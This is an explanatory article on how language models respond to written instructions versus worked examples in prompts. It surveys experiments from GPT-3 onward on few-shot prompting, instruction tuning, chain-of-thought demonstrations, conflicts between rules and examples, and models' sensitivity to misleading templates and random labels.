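# Instructions versus demonstrations in prompts: which do language models follow?

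## What are instructions and demonstrations, and how are they compared?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. The user supplies a piece of text, called the prompt, and the model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A user can specify a task in the prompt in two ways. An instruction states in words what the model should do. A demonstration is an example input with an output for it. Many prompts contain both, and since 2020 researchers have run experiments to find out how much each contributes and which one the model follows when they conflict.

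### Base models and instruction tuning

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A model with only this training is called a base model. It has no particular tendency to obey a request, because many things besides an answer can follow a request on a web page. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might go on to the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as a random web page might.

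Demonstrations offer a way around this. A series of solved examples forms a pattern, and the most likely continuation is another solved example. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed how well this works with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). They use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a task from the prompt alone, with no change to the weights. The term covers instructions as well as demonstrations. Zero-shot prompting uses no demonstrations, one-shot prompting uses one, and few-shot prompting uses several. GPT-3 typically had room for 10 to 100.

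Models that follow instructions more dependably came a year later. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions with correct responses and trained a base model further on them. They named this step instruction tuning and the resulting model FLAN. At about the same time, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) built a similar model, T0, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. In January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that its own instruction-following model, InstructGPT, had become the default for its customers.

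*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT was made. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 was trained on these. Contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the reward in a last round of training. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a few-shot prompt lowered this to 71%, so the demonstrations made up for part of the missing training, but not most of it.

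Instruction tuning gives models practice with demonstrations as well as instructions. Some of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues' contractors wrote consisted of an instruction followed by several worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues also use the word "demonstrations" for the example responses the contractors wrote. Training on those responses changes the model's weights, whereas a demonstration in the sense used here is part of the prompt and does not change the weights.

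### One task in two forms

Suppose that a user wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative. As an instruction, the prompt might read:

```
Decide whether this film review is positive or negative.

Review: A comedy without a single laugh.
Label:
```

With four demonstrations and no instruction, it might read:

```
Review: A warm, funny comedy with a terrific cast.
Label: positive

Review: Two hours of gunfire and not one idea.
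Label: negative

Review: The jokes are uneven, but I laughed all the way home.
Label: positive

Review: Splendid car chases, and I was bored by every one.
Label: negative

Review: A comedy without a single laugh.
Label:
```

To combine an instruction with demonstrations, the user puts the instruction's first line above the four demonstrations. Wei and colleagues instead repeat the instruction before each demonstration.

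The instruction states a rule that applies to every review, including kinds that appear in none of the examples. But it doesn't specify whether the answer should be one word or a sentence with reasons, or what to do with a review that praises the actors and criticizes the script. Brown and colleagues illustrate this problem with the request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash", which leaves even a person unsure what the table should contain and how it should look.

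The four demonstrations show that the answer should be a single lower-case word. They also cover mixed reviews, since the last two each combine praise with complaint and have labels that match the reviewer's overall verdict. But they leave the labeling rule ambiguous, because both positive reviews are of comedies and both negative ones are of action films, so "comedies are positive" fits the labels as well as sentiment does. The two rules give opposite answers for the comedy without a laugh.

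If a feature is unrelated to the task and is independently and equally likely to be present or absent in each review, the probability that it lines up with all *n* labels, in one direction or the other, is 2^(1−*n*). With four demonstrations that is one in eight, so about a dozen out of a hundred such features will fit perfectly. With twenty it is about one in 500,000. When a feature is correlated with the labels, as in a collection where comedies do get better reviews, further examples from the same collection remove the ambiguity more slowly.

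People face the same trade-off when they teach each other. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) paired participants in an online game in which the learner collected coloured shapes. The teacher knew what each shape was worth and either sent chat messages or played a round for the learner to watch. When teachers could see the learner's colours and shapes, the two methods worked about equally well, with mean scores of 100 for chat and 98 for demonstration. When teachers could not see them, the mean score for chat fell to 59, the same as for players with no teacher, while the mean for demonstration was 105. But only learners who got messages from a teacher with the full view gave the right weight to the most valuable combination, a particular colour together with a circle. When a teacher picks up a pink circle, the learner can't tell whether the colour matters, the shape, or both.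 The teacher can explain this in words if both of them know what the words refer to.

### The model's own habit

A model's output may not depend on either the instructions or the demonstrations. Training leaves the model with default answers that it tends to give when the prompt does not steer it otherwise. For example, given a glowing review followed by "Sentiment:" and a blank, it tends to answer "positive".

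Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested whether models follow an instruction that conflicts with their habit, with no demonstrations in the prompt. They gave instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and asked for the opposite of the true sentiment. On reviews that each model labelled correctly under an ordinary instruction, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) still gave the true label about 94% of the time, and the largest (27 billion) about 9%. Results for the sizes in between did not improve steadily with size and varied widely with the wording. The experimenters took the answer from the first token, which left the models no room to reason, so some of these failures may come from difficulty with the extra step of reversing a label.

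Instruction, demonstration and habit can all affect the same output. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) shows this with 870 pairs of words and one mid-sized model. The instruction redefined a word, for instance by asking the model to read "letter" as "mouse". In sentences such as "The cat chased the tiny gray ...", the redefinition raised the average probability of the substitute word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and cut that of the normal word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%, so the instruction outweighed habit. When the prompt also included one sentence that used the normal word in its normal sense, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", the model preferred the normal word again. Without a redefinition in the prompt, such sentences changed very little. Such a sentence is a looser demonstration than a labelled review, but the result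 suggests that the three influences do not have fixed weights that simply add up.

### Four experimental designs

When the instruction, the demonstrations and the model's habits all lead to the same output, experimenters can't tell from it which of them produced it. They have four main ways to deal with this problem, and each leaves something unanswered.

The simplest way to compare instructions and demonstrations is to run the same task with each and compare the scores. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% few-shot. These scores are useful for choosing a prompt, but they don't explain the gain. The demonstrations could be clarifying the task or only showing what an answer should look like. The one-shot prompt also keeps the task description, so the rise from 64.3%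 to 68.0% measures what a demonstration adds to an instruction and is little evidence of how well it would replace one. Comparisons between models are even harder to interpret. FLAN with instructions alone beat few-shot GPT-3 on 10 datasets, but both the model and the prompt were different.

To test how much each part of a prompt affects a model's performance, researchers corrupt one part and check whether performance drops. They replace the instruction with an irrelevant or misleading one, or give the demonstrations random labels. A large drop shows that the corrupted part mattered, but the absence of a drop is much harder to interpret. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, recount an earlier finding by Min and colleagues that random labels barely hurt performance, which suggests that the models classified the inputs largely using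 what they had learned in training. Models may still use the labels when that knowledge doesn't help. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, used tasks in which the model has to infer the rule from the demonstrations, and found that a single demonstration with a corrupted rule lowered performance substantially.

Even when the labels are random, models may still rely on the layout of the examples and the set of possible labels, as Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) point out in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. Flipping the labels, so that every "positive" becomes "negative" and vice versa, is more informative than randomizing them, because accuracy far below one half then shows that the model has followed the flipped labels.

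A different approach is to choose demonstrations that fit two rules equally well. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, labelled positive film reviews 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the labels could stand for either sentiment or topic. They then tested the model on positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews, where the two rules disagree. The model's accuracy on a rule is the share of test reviews it labels as that rule would, and the accuracies on the two rules add up to 1. GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment, which is another example of habit, here a preference for one rule over another. The experimenters can then add an instruction that names one rule and measure how much the accuracies change.

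Tamkin and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly. Each of their sentences has two features, such as an animal and an outdoor location, and the instruction either names the one that decides the label or has "[category withheld]" in its place. The labels and layout are the same in both versions, so any gain must come from the information about the task in the instruction. The demonstrations never contradict the instruction, so the design cannot show how a model would handle such a conflict. It also cannot detect rules that the experimenters did not think of, because a model that used some unrelated feature would score about one half on both rules, the same as a model that guessed.

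That leaves outright contradiction. In a conflict experiment the instruction and the demonstrations call for different outputs, and the instruction-following rate is the share of trials in which the output obeys the instruction. With film reviews, habit can easily distort this rate. For a glowing review, the possibilities are these:

| Instruction | Demonstrations | "positive" agrees with | "negative" agrees with |
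|---|---|---|---|
| Give the true sentiment | True labels | instruction, demonstrations, habit | none of them |
| Give the true sentiment | Flipped labels | instruction, habit | demonstrations |
| Give the opposite | True labels | demonstrations, habit | instruction |
| Give the opposite | Flipped labels | habit | instruction, demonstrations |

A model that ignored the prompt and always gave the true sentiment would have an instruction-following rate of 100% when only the demonstrations are reversed and 0% when only the instruction is reversed. Its average would be 50%, the same as for a model influenced equally by the instruction and the demonstrations. Researchers therefore need to report the two cases separately or use a task for which the model has no default answer.

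*When Specifications Conflict* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such a task. Each of its 550 conflicts consists of two mathematical functions, *f*₁ and *f*₂, and a query on which they give different results. The prompt gives one function as a written rule and the other as examples, usually ten, which never include the query. Each conflict is tested four times, to cover both orders of rule and examples and both choices of which function is the rule. A program then checks whether the model's answer matches *f*₁, *f*₂ or neither. Depending on the model, *f*₂ accounted for 50.6% to 51.7% of the answers that matched one of the functions, so the models evidently had no habit of favouring either. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) puts the contradiction in a conversation and replaces the examples with scripted earlier replies from the model.

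Swapping the parts around does not make them equally difficult. A model can apply a written rule directly, but it must first work out a rule shown in examples. If it can't, it will appear to prefer the instruction. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models within a family chose the examples more often, by as much as 29 percentage points among the GPT models when the competing rule was in plain language. Part of the apparent preference for written rules may therefore be an inability to use the examples. A control run with the examples alone would help separate preference from inability.

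## Which helps more when both describe the same task?

In 2020, GPT-3 did clearly better on many tasks with demonstrations than with an instruction alone. That advantage has since largely disappeared in school mathematics, the area researchers have re-examined most closely. Demonstrations are still useful for formats and conventions that are tedious to describe.

### GPT-3 and the reply to it

GPT-3's gains from demonstrations varied widely between tasks. Brown and colleagues found that accuracy on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, rose from 14.4% zero-shot to 25.3% with one demonstration and 41.5% few-shot. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a story or a set of instructions, accuracy rose only from 78.9% zero-shot to 79.3% few-shot. They suggested that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training text, and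 that demonstrations helped it adapt.

Translation from French to English also improved sharply, from a BLEU score of 21.2 zero-shot to 39.2 with 64 demonstrations. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations. Sixty-four sentence pairs are too few to teach French, so the model must already have known the language. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued from cases like this that demonstrations mostly help a model locate a task it has already learned. If so, better wording might help the model locate it just as well.

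Reynolds and McDonell tried two new prompts on the same translation task, using two smaller versions of GPT-3. One put "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it. The other was a statement that a masterful translator was about to translate the phrase flawlessly. On the larger version, with roughly 13 billion parameters, these scored 33.3 and 32.9 with no demonstrations, while ten demonstrations in Brown and colleagues' format scored 27.9. Adding ten demonstrations to the "French:" and "English:" prompt barely changed its score, to 33.4, and adding just one lowered it to 27.6. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and found that the model was treating the single example as part of a continuing story.

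This evidence is weaker than it looks. Brown and colleagues reported 38.3 for their 13-billion-parameter model with 64 demonstrations, and neither new prompt came near that. Reynolds and McDonell also could not reproduce the original one-shot score (they got 24.1 instead of 31.4), and they measured only one task. But changing the wording alone raised the zero-shot score from 18.7 to 33.3, so part of the apparent benefit of demonstrations came from comparing them with a weak zero-shot prompt.

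Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, compared two ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa, a 355-million-parameter model, on labelled examples. They did not measure how many demonstrations an instruction is worth, as the title might suggest. In the first version, they added a new output layer that picks a class. In the second, they rewrote each example as text with a blank, such as a passage followed by "Based on the previous passage", a yes-or-no question and a space for the answer. At each accuracy level that both versions reached, they calculated the difference in how many training examples each needed, then averaged these differences.

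The text version needed about 3,500 fewer examples on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and about 750 fewer on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it needed about 420 more. The meaning of the answer words had little effect on the MNLI saving, which was still about 3,350 examples when random first names replaced them. All these examples were used to update the model's weights, not as demonstrations in a prompt. The figures therefore show the value of phrasing a classification task as text, but not how many demonstrations an instruction can replace.

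### Definitions against demonstrations

A year later, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared instructions and demonstrations more directly in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. They collected 1,616 language tasks, each with a written definition (57 words on average) and a few examples. Reviewers checked that each definition was enough for an ordinary reader to do the task. The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 757 of the tasks and tested it on 119 others. They repeated the training with different prompt contents and tested each resulting model on every kind of prompt. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures how much the output overlaps with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

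| Prompts in training | Tested with definition | Tested with two demonstrations | Tested with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two demonstrations | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

When the test prompts matched the training prompts, two demonstrations led to scores about four points higher than a definition did, and using both worked better than either alone. Adding two more demonstrations made little difference. With four, the score was 49.8 without the definition and 53.5 with it, so the definition contributed something that extra demonstrations did not.

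The model trained only on demonstrations scored 22.4 when it was tested with a definition alone, about the same as a model trained and tested with only a short task name (21.2). Which form helps more therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, and a result from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

The model trained with both definitions and demonstrations still scored higher with two demonstrations (49.0) than with a definition (42.1). Some of this lead may come from the scoring metric, ROUGE-L, which rewards an output for having the expected words and length, since a demonstration shows both. A program that copied the output of a randomly chosen demonstration scored 28.5.

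### The decline of worked solutions

In 2022, researchers found a second use for demonstrations when they showed that models solved more math problems if the demonstrations included the intermediate steps as well as the answer. They named this method chain-of-thought prompting. Others found the same year that the words "Let's think step by step" could produce similar reasoning without demonstrations. Models of that period tended to answer immediately unless something in the prompt prevented it. Later models commonly write out their steps without being asked, so worked solutions help less.

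Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this with instruction-tuned models from several families, mainly Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. They used grade-school word problems from GSM8K and high-school competition problems from MATH. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, so they compared that instruction alone with the same instruction plus demonstrations.

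Cheng and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations, after correcting an error in how standard evaluation software scored answers. In most cases the demonstrations did no better than the instruction alone, and in many they did worse. Before the correction, demonstrations had seemed to help on GSM8K because they led models to write answers in a form the software could read. The software took the last number in the output as the answer, and it often misread the boxed answers that models gave without demonstrations. When Cheng and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations, the occasional gains were around 0.2 percentage points. Solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, made better demonstrations than the ordinary ones, and in a few settings they beat the instruction alone.

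Weaker models such as Llama 2 and the first Qwen, both with about 7 billion parameters, still gained clearly from worked solutions. The newer Qwen2.5 did best without them despite having only 1.5 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't determine whether they help. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen so many worked solutions in training that a few more in the prompt add nothing.

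They also conclude that strong models tend to ignore the demonstrations, but one of their own results fits this poorly. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B made 183 errors zero-shot and 182 with eight demonstrations, but only 91 of the errors were the same. The demonstrations changed the outcome on many problems but barely changed the total number of errors. Almost any change to a prompt can do this to some degree, so the result is not evidence that the model learned from the examples, but it is hard to say that the model ignored them.

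In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that demonstrations can reduce accuracy. On GSM8K, they tested Mathstral, a model trained specially for mathematics, and two general-purpose models, one each from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They drew demonstrations at random from the dataset and averaged over ten runs. They also tried demonstrations with solutions the model itself had written, keeping only those with correct answers. To separate reasoning from formatting, they asked each model to restate its final answer as a single number. The table gives the percentage accuracy of these restated answers, with the best result from any number of demonstrations between one and 16.

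| Model | Problem alone | "Let's think step by step" | Dataset demonstrations | Model's own solutions as demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Mathstral lost almost ten points when it saw solutions from the dataset. Qwen's loss is smaller than the text of the paper implies. In the text, Pushkin and colleagues give Qwen's best score with dataset demonstrations as 83.4%, five points below its zero-shot score. But their full results include a score of 87.6%, one point below zero-shot, with four demonstrations and no instruction about the answer format.

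The last column helps explain the harm. Mathstral scored 73.0% with eight dataset demonstrations and 83.3% with eight solutions it had written freely. The problems in both sets came from the same collection, so the writing style of the dataset's solutions seems to have caused the harm. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating an unfamiliar style distracts a model from the problem. The ten-point gap is further evidence against the idea that capable models disregard demonstrations.

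Llama gained 13 points from the dataset demonstrations. But it gained 14 when the experimenters started its response with "Let's think step by step", so the demonstrations seem to have done little beyond prompting it to show its work.

All three models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and GSM8K is an easy test for the leading models of 2026. The results suggest that stronger models would gain even less from such demonstrations, though neither group tested models that strong. The finding also matters for the scores developers report. Pushkin and colleagues measured 83.8% for Mathstral on GSM8K with the bare problem, well above the few-shot score of 77.1% published by its developer, Mistral. They argue that comparing a new prompting method with such a few-shot score makes the method look better than it is, and they recommend zero-shot scores as the baseline.

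Written help can also become less useful as models get larger. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, added written hints to the prompts for six logic and planning tasks. The hints raised Qwen2.5's average score by about three points in the 7-billion-parameter version and by just over one point in the 72-billion version. But a model can also be too weak to use written help. In six two-player games, a description of the rules and some strategies lowered the 1.5-billion version's win rate in every game, while the 14- and 32-billion versions mostly benefited. Each win rate comes from only 20 matches, so the differences in single games are unreliable.

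### When the examples have to define the task

A mathematical problem already specifies the task, so demonstrations can add only a method or a format. The comparison looks very different when the prompt has to convey the task itself. In *The First Prompt Counts the Most!*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) asked six models to write 172 short programs from pairs of inputs and outputs. For example, the pairs 17 and 34, 35 and 52, and −21 and −4 were meant to elicit a program that adds 17 to its input. If a model's program reproduced all the pairs but differed from the intended one on other inputs, the experimenters gave the model more pairs on which its program failed and let it try again, for up to five rounds.

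They then added either a keyword for the general area, such as "Arithmetic Operation" for the program above, or a full description to the pairs. The figures are the estimated percentage of programs that a model gets right at least once in five attempts.

| Model | Pairs alone | Pairs and keywords | Pairs and full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26 | 45 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-Coder (6.7 billion parameters) | 18 | 37 | 83 |
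| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 2 | 9 | 26 |

Even a vague keyword helped a lot, because it narrows down the rules the model has to consider. Without it, the models often failed in one of two ways. For the program that adds 17, Llama 2 wrote a separate line for each of the three inputs and returned zero for everything else. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with further training on code, proposed a formula that gave the wrong output for all three.

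Adding more pairs did not make up for the lack of written instructions. With ten attempts per program, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 30% of the time when each round included three pairs and 32% when it included ten. About 90% of its successes came in the first two rounds, so it rarely recovered from a wrong start by seeing where its program failed. Fu and colleagues advise users to write the first prompt carefully and to start a new conversation after several failed corrections.

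The experiment shows how much a description adds to pairs, but it has no description-only condition to show the reverse. The pairs were also random samples, and a person choosing examples to explain a task would probably pick more revealing ones. Fu and colleagues found that the choice of pairs made a large difference for some programs.

Models could write a few programs from input-output pairs but not from the original description. In most of these cases, extra information made the description hard to follow, while the relation between inputs and outputs was simple. Otherwise, descriptions worked much better than pairs, at least for these models, none of which is recent.

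### Format, tone and convention

An output shows its length, order, punctuation and tone all at once, including features that the user has never thought to put into words. Suppose that a furniture dealer wants short codes for the items in a warehouse:

```
Oak table, one leg repaired: TBL-oak-r1
Two pine chairs, no repairs: CHR-pine-r0-x2
```

These two lines show how to abbreviate the type of furniture, what to capitalize, where to put hyphens, and that a quantity appears only when there is more than one item. A written rule would need several sentences and might still omit something. But the examples do not show whether a table with two repairs to the same leg should be marked "r1" or "r2", which an instruction could specify in a few words.

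Reynolds and McDonell name three cases in which examples may be the best way to communicate a task. The task may require a format made up for it, like the dealer's codes. People may have a better-developed language for the examples than for what connects them. Or the user may already have some very instructive examples.

GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, illustrate the point about format. Nothing in the passage itself indicates that the next word must end the sentence, so the model also assigns probability to words that would continue it. When Brown and colleagues turned the test into a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several demonstrations, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. With only one demonstration, accuracy was 72.5%, lower than with none. They suggest that the model needs several demonstrations to recognize the pattern.

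Tone is hard to specify because words such as "friendly" or "formal" cover a wide range. An instruction can avoid this problem if the model already knows the desired tone by name. Reynolds and McDonell recommend naming a well-known person, or presenting the exchange as a conversation between a teacher and a student, which implies patience and simple explanations without listing them. They warn that GPT-3, if asked to point out the user's mistakes, might instead produce a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong. A company's house style usually has no such familiar name, so a few samples are likely to work better.

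Demonstrations lose their advantage over instructions when a format is easy to state. Solutions in GSM8K end with four hash signs and the answer. Pushkin and colleagues scored their models both by a strict rule that required this format and by asking for the final number. As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 16, the share of Qwen's answers in the wrong format fell from 96.5% to 4.6%, and its accuracy under the strict rule rose from 3.0% to 81.1%. Its accuracy when asked for the final number fell from 86.9% to 84.5%, so the apparent improvement was entirely in the formatting. With one demonstration and an instruction about the format, only 0.7% of answers were invalid, which means the instruction helped more than 15 further demonstrations did.

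However, models can fail to follow even a short instruction. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions and told them to reply with only the label of the correct option. On a set of difficult questions, 98.8% of the replies were valid labels when the options had numbers, but only 51.2% when they had letters and 44.1% when they had Roman numerals. Many of the invalid replies were ordinary numbers. Adding three demonstrations raised these figures to 99.4%, 58.2% and 56.1%, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Average accuracy rose in 15 of the 20 models, but the improvement was not significant for any label style.

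The averages hide large changes in opposite directions. With lettered options, three demonstrations raised the share of valid replies from 15% to 79% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and lowered it from 97% to 80% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share stayed close to zero in two Phi-3 models. Lim and Lim tested for a consistent shift across models, so their test can miss demonstrations that greatly help some models and harm others. They also compressed the models to fit on a single graphics card, which may have affected how well some of them followed the instruction.

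## Do models use what the prompt says, or only its form?

A prompt can improve a model's answers even if the model doesn't use what the prompt says. "Is this review positive?" might help only because a yes or a no tends to follow such a question, and a demonstration might help only by showing that the answer is one of two words. Two research groups tested this in 2021 and 2022, one by corrupting instructions and the other by corrupting demonstrations. Both found that performance often barely changed, but later work showed that these findings apply much less broadly.

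### Instructions for the wrong task

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021), Webson and Pavlick used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates, each a way of joining the two sentences into a prompt, in five categories:

| Category | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that ...?" |
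| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as ...?" |
| Extremely misleading | "Is the sentiment positive?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling fish flakes for stock |
| Null | None |

If models use a template as an instruction, they should do best with the first category. For most of the models, the experiment tested how quickly they learned. Webson and Pavlick wrote between 4 and 256 training examples in a template, updated the model's weights on them and measured its accuracy on new sentence pairs. These models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to 11-billion-parameter versions of T5 and T0, an instruction-tuned model based on T5. Only GPT-3 received the examples as demonstrations in the prompt, 16 at a time.

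Every model did about as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Most did much worse with no added text, so the templates did affect their performance. Results with misleading templates were less consistent. Webson and Pavlick write that each model did better with instructive templates than with at least one kind of misleading template, but their significance tests show no such difference for GPT-3 or the smallest T5.

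With no examples in the prompt, the models without instruction tuning scored only slightly above chance, so only T0 could provide useful evidence. T0++, the version with the most varied training, did significantly better with instructive templates than with each of the other categories. Yet it scored 78% with a template that asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the template would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

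The answer words made a bigger difference. When Webson and Pavlick swapped "yes" and "no", ALBERT's median accuracy after 32 examples was 22 points lower. Models often did better with a misleading template and the answers "yes" and "no" than with a good template and the answers "cat" and "dog". The meaning of the answer words therefore affected the models, even where the meaning of the instruction seemed not to.

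Webson and Pavlick had assumed that a person would do badly with an irrelevant or misleading instruction. Two years later, they and two colleagues tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023). They recruited people online and gave each person a single test item before any others, with no feedback. When the text between the two sentences was irrelevant, people mostly judged whether one sentence followed from the other anyway. With a remark about Middle English, for example, people scored 79%, T0++ 83% and GPT-4 75%. Good performance with an irrelevant template therefore doesn't show that a model handles instructions differently from a person.

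People and most of the models did respond differently to misleading instructions. These were tested on sentence pairs for which the task in the instruction and the inference task call for opposite answers, so each answer showed which task the person or model had done. People usually did the task in the instruction. T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, tended to judge inference regardless. GPT-4 responded more like people, but its results varied widely with the wording. When the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people never gave the inference answer, while GPT-4 gave it on all five test items.

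### Demonstrations with random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran the parallel test on demonstrations. They tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, and used each in two ways, which they count as 12 models. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, while the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable. The tests covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations in the prompt.

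Demonstrations with correct labels generally beat no demonstrations. Replacing those labels with random ones lowered most models' performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When there are only two labels, about half of the random ones are correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a small model with extra training on prompts full of demonstrations, kept 92% of its improvement over no demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% in multiple choice, but its classification performance fell by nearly 10%.

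The averages also hide some large losses. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by almost 14 points on a set of sentences from financial news. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), an early reply, re-examined the experiments and argued that models were not consistently insensitive to labels across settings.

Min and colleagues then looked for the features of demonstrations that did matter. Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from another source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of their setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered the direct models' scores by 5 to 16 points. Showing only inputs or only labels worked about as badly as showing no demonstrations. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and what format to use, while the model has already learned which answer goes with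 which input. They suspected that instructions work the same way, and cited Webson and Pavlick's results as partial confirmation.

The set of labels in the demonstrations can strongly constrain a model's answers. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models with up to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations of simple tasks, such as deciding whether a description fits a dog or a cat. With a balanced mix of labels, the models recognized between 51% and 86% of the dog descriptions. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", no model recognized more than 12%. When Liu instead used five nonsense words as labels, including "foo" and "vex", the models placed 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

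Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the demonstrations as a complete list of allowed answers, and that this is retrieval rather than inference. But a model that learned sensibly from the prompt could behave in much the same way, because eight "cat" labels are good evidence that the answer is always "cat", and eight nonsense labels are good evidence that the next label will be nonsense too. On either interpretation, random labels are harmless only if they come from the right set.

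### Which parts of a definition matter?

A model may use only some of the kinds of information in a longer instruction. In *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023), Yin, Vig and colleagues tested this with the task definitions that Wang, Mishra and colleagues collected for Super-NaturalInstructions. They sorted the content of every definition into eight types, such as descriptions of the input, lists of the possible labels and explanations of what each label means. Then they deleted one or more types from all the definitions, retrained the model and tested it on new tasks with the same deletions. Every prompt also contained two demonstrations. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for two sizes of T5.

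| Definition in the prompt | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| Without secondary details | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| Without any description of the input | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Without any information about labels | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Complete, with the words shuffled | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| Replaced by a few keywords and the labels | 46.8 | 53.2 |
| None | 43.6 | 44.3 |

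Deleting the label information lowered performance as much as deleting the whole definition. The secondary details made up 44% of the text, and the smaller model did slightly better without them. The larger model lost about 1.5 points without them, which suggests that it used more of the definition. Descriptions of the input made little difference to either model, perhaps because the two demonstrations already showed what the inputs looked like.

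A further comparison shows that models use a definition for more than its list of possible answers. On classification tasks whose labels had appeared in training, deleting the list of labels had no effect, but deleting the explanations of what the labels meant lowered scores by 13 points. A label such as "yes" means something different in each task, and the models seem to have used the explanations to work out which meaning applied. On tasks with new labels, the list mattered more: deleting it lowered scores by 16 points, compared with 6 for the explanations.

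Yin and colleagues also wrote a program that deletes phrases from a task definition as long as the model's score on 100 examples does not fall. With about 60% of the text removed, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on another 100 examples from each task rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The shortened definitions kept 80% of the label explanations and about a third of the input descriptions. The program needs solved examples of each task to decide what to delete, so some of this improvement may come from fitting the wording to the task.

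In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), Kung and Peng studied what instruction tuning itself teaches models. They used the same collection of tasks and the 770-million-parameter T5. For classification tasks, they cut each definition down to its list of labels, and for most other tasks they removed the definition entirely. Models trained and tested on these reduced prompts did almost as well as models given full definitions. Here too, each prompt included two demonstrations from which the model could infer the task.

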